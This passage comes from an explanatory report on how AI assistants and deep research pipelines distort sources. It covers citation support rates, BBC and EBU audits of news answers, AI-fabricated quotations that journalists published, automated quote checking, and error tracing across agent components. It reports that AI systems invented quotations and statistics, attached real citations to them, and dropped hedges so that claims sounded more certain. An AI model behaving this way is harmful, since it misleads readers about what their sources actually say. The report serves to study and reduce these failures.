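The support rate also depends on the questions. In the same study, nearly 80% of answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared with only about 30% of answers to questions based on posts in a Reddit medical forum. Oumi, the developer of HallOumi, used that verifier and found that 67% of statements in AI Overviews were supported, while Agnoli and colleagues got 47.1% with the same verifier. The choice of verifier can also raise or lower the rate. HallOumi was stricter than people, while the model judge in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) was usually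 more lenient than the researchers who checked it.

Comparisons are more reliable within one study, where every system answers the same questions and the same judge grades the answers. Gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini in the test by Onweller and colleagues is large enough that citation style alone probably doesn't explain it.

### How often readers open the cited pages

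This matters more because readers rarely check the cited pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing activity that 900 adults in the United States agreed to share, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the details. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% without one.

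The difference between 8% and 15% could partly reflect the kinds of searches that bring up an overview, although it remained after the researchers controlled for several features of the search. A randomized field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found a difference in the same direction: AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

People who use chatbots seem to check references a little more often, at least when they are in a study. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any system's users. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

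Readers often have little to gain from opening a source, such as when they want to know when a football game starts. Those who do click don't necessarily compare the page with the sentence that cites it, and even if they do, they can easily miss a changed "may."

Readers who don't open the cited pages have only the answer itself to go by, and it is a poor guide to whether the citations support it. Among the search engines that Liu and colleagues tested, those whose answers people rated as more useful had less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96, though from only four systems). Agnoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which the mere presence of citations made people trust an answer more.

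## Are quotations and news reports passed on accurately?

Readers who never open a cited page may still trust a quotation, because they take the words between quotation marks to be the source's own. That trust is misplaced when an AI assistant puts its own paraphrase inside the marks. In April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The newspaper later explained in an editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation".

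The summary might have been fair without the quotation marks. They falsely presented its wording as Poilievre's own, even if it described his views well.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word, given the text so far and any page in its input. It writes quotations the same way, without switching to a copying mode. Models can still copy a passage in their input well, because the passage's next word is usually the most likely one. But they sometimes substitute a more familiar phrase. A model working from notes, a summary or memory has no original wording to copy, though it can still write something that sounds like the speaker.

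Changes to a quotation can be very small. After the singer Liam Payne died, his family said that he would "forever live in our hearts" and praised his "kind, funny and brave soul". Perplexity changed these phrases to "live forever" and "kind, loving, and brave". The new wording reads just as naturally, so a reader without the original has no reason to doubt it.

### Two studies by broadcasters

The BBC published that example in *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (February 2025). In December 2024 its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, instructing them to use BBC News sources where possible. Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers on subjects they knew well, without seeing which assistant had written each one. They found significant issues of some kind in 51% of the answers.

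The BBC's study documented real errors in AI answers but misdescribed two of its results. It reported that 13% of quotes from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article, but it calculated this by dividing eight faulty quotations by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations. Some answers contained more than one quotation, so the share of quotations with a fault was lower than 13%. The BBC also reported that 19% of answers citing its content introduced factual errors. It calculated this by dividing 45 errors by about 240 answers, so an answer with three errors was counted three times.

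The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, on a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible, and its journalists rated the answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers they rated.

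| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue | Answers with significantly inaccurate quotations, among those with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% of 190 |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 11% of 573, combined with Perplexity |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | see ChatGPT |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% of 290 |
| All | 45% | 31% | 12% of 1,053 |

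Sourcing problems, which include giving no sources at all, contributed most to the 45% figure, so it is not a rate of distorted news. Gemini had so many of these problems that leaving it out would lower the overall figure to about 34%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rate was similar across the four assistants, at 18% to 22%.

Even the accuracy figure combines different kinds of error. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, which is a failure to find or use recent information. Other errors were paraphrases that changed the source's meaning. A Spanish source suggested that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "preparation", but ChatGPT reported that he lacked "experience". ChatGPT also wrote that British police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison.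 According to the cited BBC article, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called this "materially unfair" to the police.

For quotations, the raters checked both the wording and the name of the speaker. Some of the faulty quotations had no visible origin. Gemini, for example, quoted a description of Hungary's leader Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" and cited a page that did not contain it. Others were plainly paraphrases. Sharon Graham, the head of a British trade union, had said that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The sum is right and the meaning is close, but few of the words are hers. Changing "mitigation" to "compensation" also narrows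 her complaint, since an employer can soften a pay cut without paying compensation.

ChatGPT reported that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called US tariffs a "stupid trade war", but his actual words were "a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks. Radio-Canada's rater thought ChatGPT had probably extended the quotation to include the reporters' words.

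A weakness of both studies is that publishers judged how AI companies treated the publishers' own work. The raters knew the subject better than most people could, but their employers were also asking for tighter control of these products. A small test found only moderate agreement among the BBC's raters. The two quotation figures, 13% and 12%, aren't comparable, because the first is a share of quotations and the second is a share of answers.

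In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, which suggests some improvement. The comparison is loose because the first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones. Neither the BBC nor the EBU seems to have published a 2026 round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's July 2026 call for stricter accountability for AI companies, still gives the October 2025 figures. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots, most of them newer, 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting, but the questions tested facts, not quotations.

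### Altered quotations in print

Professional journalists have published quotations fabricated by AI tools, and in three cases from 2026 the outlet or the journalist admitted it. In February the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article after Scott Shambaugh, an engineer it quoted, pointed out that he had never said the words. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologized for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

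The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, had been trying to get exact quotations. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards was ill and was testing an AI tool meant to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for an outline. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for the original.

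In March the publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, over his newsletter about journalism. Fifteen of its 53 posts contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. Vandermeersch wrote in *I am admitting my mistake* that he had worked from AI summaries of reports and trusted them, and that he should have presented the words as paraphrases.

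One of the people he misquoted rejects that explanation in Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). The writer looked for any occasion when they might have said something about "immersive knowledge", as the newsletter claimed, and found none, so there was nothing to paraphrase. Removing the quotation marks can turn an altered quotation into an acceptable paraphrase, but an invented quotation has to be deleted.

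According to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a reader wrote to the reporter the day after publication to say that the false Poilievre quotation did not appear in his speeches from March. The newspaper corrected the article 16 days later.

We can't tell from these cases how often journalists publish altered quotations, because most of these quotations probably go unnoticed. But the cases do show that expertise is little protection. Edwards covered artificial intelligence, and Vandermeersch had often warned colleagues about this mistake. The damage can also spread to people who never used the AI tool. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

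### Finding the source of a quotation

AI search tools were surprisingly bad at identifying the source of a news excerpt when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight of them in March 2025 for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took one excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

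The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Futurism reported that error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some publishers blocked the tools from reading their sites, but a tool that couldn't find an article for that reason should have reported this.

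Unlike the broadcasters' studies, this test gave the tools the exact words and asked them to name the source, so it doesn't measure how often they alter quotations. It does suggest that asking a chatbot where a quotation comes from is a poor way to verify it, at least with tools of that generation. An exact text search is faster and more reliable.

### Checking a quotation automatically

To check a quotation, a program first removes differences that don't matter, a step called normalization. It converts the quotation and the source page to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones, turns line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces, and rejoins words that the page layout split with a hyphen. It must not remove too much, since deleting all punctuation would turn a dose of 1.5 mg into 15 mg. The program then searches the page for the quotation as one unbroken string.

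If the quotation contains an ellipsis or a word in square brackets, the program splits it there and searches for each piece separately. The pieces should appear close together in the source and in the same order. A person still needs to read what the ellipsis replaced. Suppose a source reads "The drug is safe for adults but untested in children." The quotation "The drug is safe for ... children" would pass, because both pieces appear close together and in the right order.

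When the search fails, the program can look for the most similar passage. One common measure is the edit distance $d$, the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. If the longer version has $n$ words, then

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{n}.$$

Perplexity's 22-word version of the Payne statement differs from the original by 4 edits, a similarity of 82%. Its version of Graham's sentence differs from the original by 9 edits. The original is 16 words long from "our members" onward, so the similarity is 44%.

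A small change can reverse a quotation's meaning and still leave a high similarity score. Dropping the word "not" from a 20-word quotation, for example, leaves a similarity of 95%. A near match helps the writer find the original and restore its exact words, but the program shouldn't count it as a pass.

The table applies the check to five quotations from the two broadcasters' studies.

| Quotation | Result | What was wrong |
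|---|---|---|
| The Payne family's statement | Near match, 82% | A few words changed |
| Graham on pay cuts | Weak match, 44% | Paraphrased throughout |
| Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" | No match | Apparently invented |
| A police source on the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley | No match on the cited page, but a match in another BBC article | Wrong page cited |
| The US–Ukraine minerals deal as "balanced and fair" | Exact match | Attributed to President Zelensky, but said by one of his ministers |

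The police quotation is a reason to search every page the assistant has collected before calling a quotation invented. Translation can also cause false alarms. If an assistant answers in German and quotes a speech given in English, the words can't match the original even when the translation is good, so checking the quotation requires a published translation or a bilingual reader.

The misattributed quotation in the minerals deal example is a more serious problem because it passes a text search. The cited page contains the quoted words and names the right speaker, but the search checks only the words. Perplexity made a similar mistake with "passive, slow and disjointed", a criticism of the Welsh government's early response to the pandemic. It attributed the phrase to the official Covid-19 inquiry's report, but the speaker was a lawyer for bereaved families. The false attribution makes one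 side's argument look like an official finding. A checker therefore has to compare the speaker's name as well as the words.

The check also doesn't cover anything outside quotation marks. ChatGPT and Copilot both described the proposed restrictions on assisted dying in the UK as "strict" and cited the BBC. The word came from the member of parliament who had introduced the bill, and opponents disagreed with it. The assistants copied the word correctly but dropped the quotation marks and the speaker, which presented an opinion as fact.

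### Exact words that mislead

A quotation can have the right words and the right speaker and still mislead. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Extractive is not Faithful* (2023) that a summary made entirely of sentences copied from its source can misrepresent that source. For example, a copied sentence that begins with "he" may seem to refer to someone else without the sentence before it. A copied objection may look like the author's own view if the author's reply is left out.

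When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as if it were a news report. It also changed the wording slightly, but even an exact quotation would have misled readers who didn't know the speaker was joking.

Assistants can also present old news as current. In December 2024, BBC researchers asked Copilot for the latest on the Scottish independence debate. Copilot relied on a single BBC page from 2022 and wrote that First Minister Nicola Sturgeon, who had since left office, had "recently" launched a campaign for a referendum. An exact-match check would not catch this problem, because a word-for-word quotation from that page would pass even though the information was two years out of date.

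A program can show the sentences around each quotation and the source's date and type, but a person or a verifier still has to judge whether this context changes the quotation's meaning. That judgment is also needed when a writing procedure extracts quotations before drafting. Doing so can keep the words intact, but the selected passage may still mislead on its own.

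## At which step of an automated research system do errors enter?

A claim has more chances to change in a deep research system because several components rewrite the text between the source and the report. In most of these systems, a search engine finds pages, and a searcher condenses them into extracts or short summaries. A researcher turns the searcher's output into notes with citations. An orchestrator assigns the research tasks and later assembles the notes into the final report. Each component usually calls a language model separately and receives mainly what earlier components produced, so the searcher may be the only one that reads the page itself.

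A reader can't tell from a wrong sentence in the report which component caused the error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a common set of research tasks. AI-Q has a planner that drafts an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the report chapter by chapter before the orchestrator edits it.

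### Checking one component at a time

Hirsch and colleagues compare each component's output with its input, whereas an ordinary audit compares a sentence in the final report with the page it cites. They treat the input as correct, so a component that accurately repeats an earlier mistake passes.

In an invented example, an orchestrator receives two notes about the dulaglutide trial. The first cites source 1 and reports better blood sugar control than on placebo. The second cites source 2 and reports no effect on body-mass index. The orchestrator writes "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in youths but did not change their body-mass index" and cites only source 1. The test has five steps and uses a language model (GPT-5 mini) as the judge.

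1. The judge copies out every passage in the notes that supports the sentence. Here the two notes together support all of it.
2. It identifies the citations that belong to each passage: source 1 for the first note and source 2 for the second.
3. It sets aside any passage without a citation and checks whether the rest still supports the sentence. Both notes have citations, so nothing changes.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations, which here means source 1.
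5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence, and checks support again. Only the first note remains, and it doesn't mention body-mass index, so the sentence fails for insufficient citations.

Small changes to the example produce the other three errors.

| Situation | Verdict | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Neither note mentions body-mass index | Hallucination | Step 1 |
| The note on body-mass index has no citation | Reliance on uncited input | Step 3 |
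| Both notes have citations, but the sentence has none | Uncited output | Step 5 |
| The sentence cites source 1 but not source 2 | Insufficient citations | Step 5 |

Every row contains the same true sentence. It goes beyond what the orchestrator's input supports only in the first row. In the other rows, the error is in the citations.

Paraphrase drift would count as a hallucination here, because the category covers any sentence the input only partly supports. But the test is probably poor at catching it, because the judge's instructions define full support as support for "most information" in the sentence. A sentence whose only error is a dropped "may" could easily pass.

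To check the method, graduate students labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labeled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final label exactly in 76% of cases. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the students. This is high enough to tell a component that fails on most sentences from one that rarely fails, but differences of a few points mean little.

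### Condensing one page and combining many

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 tasks and checked up to ten sentences per component per task, for a total of 110 to 200 sentences per component.

| System | Component | Model | Main input | Sentences with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts | Tavily search service | One page | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | Tavily search service | All pages returned for a query | 62.0% |
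| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | Extracts and summaries | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | Extracts and summaries | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | Notes and plan | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts | GPT-5 nano | One page | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | GPT-5 nano | One page | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | Searcher's output | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | Researchers' notes | 61.6% |
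| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | Reporter's draft | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | gpt-oss-20b | One page | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | Search results and pages | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | Notes and page summaries | 92.5% |

Components that summarized a single page made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences, and most components that combined material from several pages made them far more often. Model size can't fully explain the difference. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in MS-Agent, made one mistake in 110 sentences when it summarized single pages, while the larger GPT-5 mini made mistakes in most of the sentences it wrote as the reporter.

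The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a summary of one page can hardly cite the wrong page. But citation errors account for only a small part of the gap. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher, 92% of those by MS-Agent's researcher and 78% of those by MS-Agent's reporter. Multiplying these shares by the mistake rates gives unsupported content in about 56%, 43% and 48% of the sentences checked. The same calculation gives about 10% for AI-Q's orchestrator and zero for MS-Agent's.

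The two orchestrators may do better because they run on stronger models. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and most of its mistakes at every stage are hallucinations. Running one of these systems with the same strong model in every role would separate the effect of the model from that of the task, but nobody has done this yet.

### Where the final report's errors begin

A component's mistakes matter less if its output never reaches the report. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also started from each unsupported sentence in the final reports and worked backward. They tested the orchestrator first. If its sentence passed, they followed the supporting passages to the component that had written them and tested that one. They repeated this until they found a failure or reached an original page.

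| System | Citation recall of the report | Components where errors arose | Hallucinations, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

In the two systems with stronger models, most of these errors are lost or incomplete citations. Of the 200 errors that arose at AI-Q's orchestrator, about 30% were hallucinations, and nearly half were sentences with no citation, although the notes behind them had one. For example, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price. The orchestrator reported the plan correctly but dropped the citation. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the code numbers of the system's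 internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. Such a report is hard to check, but it doesn't necessarily overstate its sources. TrajectoryKit's problem is more serious because its orchestrator repeatedly cited real pages for precise statistics it had invented.

A hallucination in this scheme can still be true. In its account of a Japanese consumer study, AI-Q's orchestrator included details that were not in its notes, but some of them do appear in the cited paper. The model had probably learned them in training.

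The tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share, because it works backward from the end and stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher invents a number and the orchestrator then loses its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure therefore shows where a repair would first take effect, but it doesn't show that the notes were sound.

Some errors pass through every later stage uncorrected. In one AI-Q run, the searcher wrote that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian users. None of the retrieved pages mentioned such a commitment. The researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator wrote of "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases" with three citations. In another run, a researcher invented a scheduling feature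 for Google's cloud software, along with commands for it. The orchestrator described the feature more vaguely, which made the invention harder to spot, and kept the link to Google's real documentation.

Commercial systems show less of their intermediate work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what they could from the web pages of five such systems, including OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's, and added one open system from Salesforce. They used 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause errors, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Between 22% and 32% of claims were not supported by the pages a system cited or, for intermediate claims, had retrieved. But other pages the system had retrieved did support a third of these unsupported claims at OpenAI, about half at Google and two-thirds at Salesforce. Citing the wrong page is therefore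 a large part of the problem in commercial systems too.

Zhan and colleagues locate errors earlier in the process than Hirsch and colleagues do. In OpenAI's and Google's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors came in the first third of the research. The two findings are compatible, because Zhan and colleagues counted only errors that led to others, and an early error has more later steps to affect. Such effects on the research plan were rare, with at most 1.8% of any system's planned actions building on an earlier hallucination.

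### Giving the writer more of the source

AI-Q's extracts were its most reliable material and its researcher's notes were the least reliable, so Hirsch and colleagues tried removing the notes. They gave the orchestrator the extracts from the pages each note cited instead. In a separate experiment, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation. Both experiments covered 50 tasks.

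| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The gains are modest, but they come with no loss in measured quality. The recall gains of about 5 points are only slightly larger than the standard errors (3.2 to 4.1 points), so chance could account for some of the improvement. The precision gain from using extracts is more convincing.

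The added instruction mainly changed how the orchestrator cited sources. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation faults overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of the other two kinds, incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes, must have grown. Perhaps the model often added some of the needed citations but not all of them. The instruction also did nothing to stop a researcher from inventing a claim and citing a real page for it, and the researcher's share of the remaining errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

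A study of a much smaller system also suggests that models write better when they see more of the source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) ran a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, on 63 research questions taken from recent papers. He varied how many characters of each source the model saw while writing, and compared the pages the system found with the sources those papers cited.

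When the system used its own search results, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% at 400 characters per source to 58% at 1,500. When it used the authors' references, the share rose from 37% to 58%. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. A second automatic judge also found a clear rise in both conditions.

The text always began with the title and abstract, so 400 characters covered little more than the title and a sentence or two. A model writing a detailed claim from so little text is likely to fill in missing details. But the longer excerpts also reached later parts of the paper, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its position. It also used only one model, and no person checked the judges' verdicts on these papers. Even with 1,500 characters, 42% of cited claims had no support.

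In a separate set of short reports, Chaganti also tried repairing finished drafts. Deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations raised the share of supported claims from 44% to between 66% and 69%. But the repaired drafts cited 27% to 30% of the papers they should have cited, down from 39%. A combined score, the product of the two measures, barely improved, from 0.17 to at most 0.20.

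Onweller and colleagues found that support fell as systems searched longer. Chaganti made a different change, showing the model more text from each source without asking it to search for more sources.

Going back to the original material also helps when a system summarizes its own work. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight AI agents play small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. On the ten games where such notes lost the most, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.65 points out of 5 in the later rounds, compared with 4.24 for a single agent that remembered every round. When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier rounds instead of only the previous note, the average rose to 3.47, although the notes did not get longer. Asking for a revised note or a structured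 ledger made little difference. These agents had to discover rules, which is harder than reporting what a page says, but a research system that summarizes its own earlier summaries loses access to the evidence in the same way.

### Do small losses add up?

A qualifier must survive every step to reach the reader. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of three components keeps a given "may" 90% of the time, that the components act independently, and that none restores a qualifier once it has gone. The chance that it reaches the report is

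$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729,$$

or about 73%. A loss that looks tolerable at each step removes more than a quarter of the qualifiers by the end. The assumption that nothing restores them is reasonable when later components can't see the source. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a component can settle on an uncertain answer and pass on only the answer, which the next component then treats as established.

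Nobody appears to have measured how often qualifiers survive each step in a working research system, and the closest measurements differ widely. In the news article Ghafouri and Ferrara sent through their chains, about half of the hedged statements were gone after one step. At that rate, one in eight would survive three steps, but the article contained just two marked hedges. The name of the city survived all 100 steps. In the notes Liu graded, a rule stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 87% to 89% of the time. This is close to the rate in the illustration, although Liu graded rules rather than qualifiers.

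Losses can also be close to zero. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models relay work briefs, each with 12 facts such as names, quantities and deadlines, and told them to pass on everything. After six steps, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters had kept only 61% to 82%. The facts did not include hedges, and a research system has to select and condense, so its task is closer to the one that Ghafouri and Ferrara set. Still, the result shows that relaying text need not damage it, so the growth in certainty that Belem and colleagues saw under repeated paraphrasing is not an inevitable effect of having many steps.

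A model that relays messages accurately also passes on their mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the chain, the small model carried the wrong name to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The model could not have detected the error from the message alone, just as AI-Q's orchestrator could not have detected a problem from the Space Force notes.

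The illustration also assumes that losses are spread evenly, which may be wrong. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields and then reverse the edits. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them, which should restore the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

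About 80% of the damage came from a few bad rounds of editing, each of which lowered a document's score by at least 10 points out of 100. Other rounds left the document nearly perfect. Over 20 edits, 62% of Gemini's runs and 45% of GPT-5.4's had no such drop. Editing whole files is a different task from citing sources, and newer models may do better. But if research systems fail in the same way, most of their notes will be accurate and a few will be badly wrong, and a spot check of two or three notes could easily miss the bad ones.

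The form of a note also affects whether its qualifiers survive summarization. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, with the uncertainty either in a labeled certainty field or in a parenthesis such as "(unconfirmed)". Models then compressed eight notes at a time into 25 words or even 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the uncertainty in only 30% of the labeled notes and 14% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. Making the parenthesis longer did not help. Research notes rarely face such tight limits, so the benefit of labels could be smaller in practice.

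## Why do models strengthen what they summarize?

When Belem and colleagues put single sentences in the prompt, the models they tested strengthened them. A claim can therefore become stronger without passing through several components, and confusion between documents can't be the whole explanation.

Chance doesn't explain the strengthening either. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a firm verb could sometimes replace a cautious one by chance. Belem and colleagues repeated the scientific tasks with the randomness switched off, so that each model always chose the most probable word. Changes in certainty became 9% to 20% more common, depending on the model, and most of the extra changes were increases. Firmer wording therefore seems to be the default for these models. There are at least six possible reasons, and several could apply at once.

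### Cutting words

A summary has to leave out words, and hedges are easy to leave out because a sentence usually stays grammatical without them. If this were the only cause, a model would make a text sound more certain when shortening it but not when rewriting it at the same length.

Certainty rises more often when the text gets shorter. Belem and colleagues found this in a regression that controlled for the model and for how close the original and rewritten texts were in meaning. But news rewriting still raised certainty more often than paraphrasing after they controlled for length. Saving space also can't explain why many news rewrites became firmer while staying almost the same length.

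Shortening also can't explain the shift from past to present tense, the most common change Peters and Chin-Yee counted, because "is superior" has as many words as "was superior". It better explains omitted limits, such as the "through 26 weeks" missing from the dulaglutide summary.

Cutting text may matter more in ordinary use than in these tests. The scientific sentences averaged 29 words and the models returned one sentence for each, whereas a research assistant may reduce a whole paper to a paragraph. Belem and colleagues had models rewrite the same abstracts at about full length and in one sentence, but they report the results of the two tasks together, so their evidence on length is correlational.

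### Imitating press releases and science news

Models learn from text written by people, who also strengthen research findings. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases on health-related research issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011. They compared each release with the research paper behind it and any related news stories, 668 in total. They counted a text as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in one of three ways.

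| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did | News stories that exaggerated, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% of 213 | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% |
| A bolder leap from animals or cells to people | 36% of 105 | 86% | 10% |

The first column covers only the press releases to which each question applied. According to the paper's abstract, 40% of "the press releases" contained exaggerated advice, but the 85 that did are only 18% of all 462.

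Exaggeration in the news usually accompanied exaggeration in the press release. The study is observational, so it can't show that journalists copied the releases. A scientist might have made the same exaggerated claim to both the press office and a reporter. Exaggeration also didn't clearly increase coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% got news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that exaggerated causal claims later became less common in press releases.

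Wührl and colleagues found that science news made 33% of the findings it reported sound more certain than the paper did. The news version was more general in 42.5% of cases and less general in 28.5%. Across news and tweets, certainty changed in 60% of cases and rose in about 33%, so it fell in about 27%. People therefore raised certainty only slightly more often than they lowered it, although the annotators' low agreement makes all these rates rough.

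The wording of the models' news rewrites supports the idea of imitation. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered" and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". Claude and Gemini also showed the largest increases in how often they changed certainty when the task switched from paraphrasing to news. The models changed certainty less often in radiology reports, which have established conventions for expressing degrees of doubt.

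But a model that merely reproduced average science journalism would change certainty at most about half as often as these models did. Perhaps models exaggerate the genre when told to write like a *New York Times* journalist. The models also changed certainty in many of their scientific paraphrases, where the instructions didn't mention journalism.

Models may in turn be changing how people write. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from four machine learning conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. At 177 words per abstract, that is from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000.

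Jang and colleagues argue that changing research norms would also have made assertive words more common, so the pattern suggests that models are removing caution. That argument is weak, because researchers could have started hedging less without becoming more emphatic. The comparison also doesn't identify which papers a model helped to write. Liang and colleagues, whom Jang and colleagues cite, estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to all the later abstracts, removing every hedge from the modified ones would not quite account for the drop. Either models modified far more of these abstracts, or something else also reduced hedging.

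### Rewards for sounding sure

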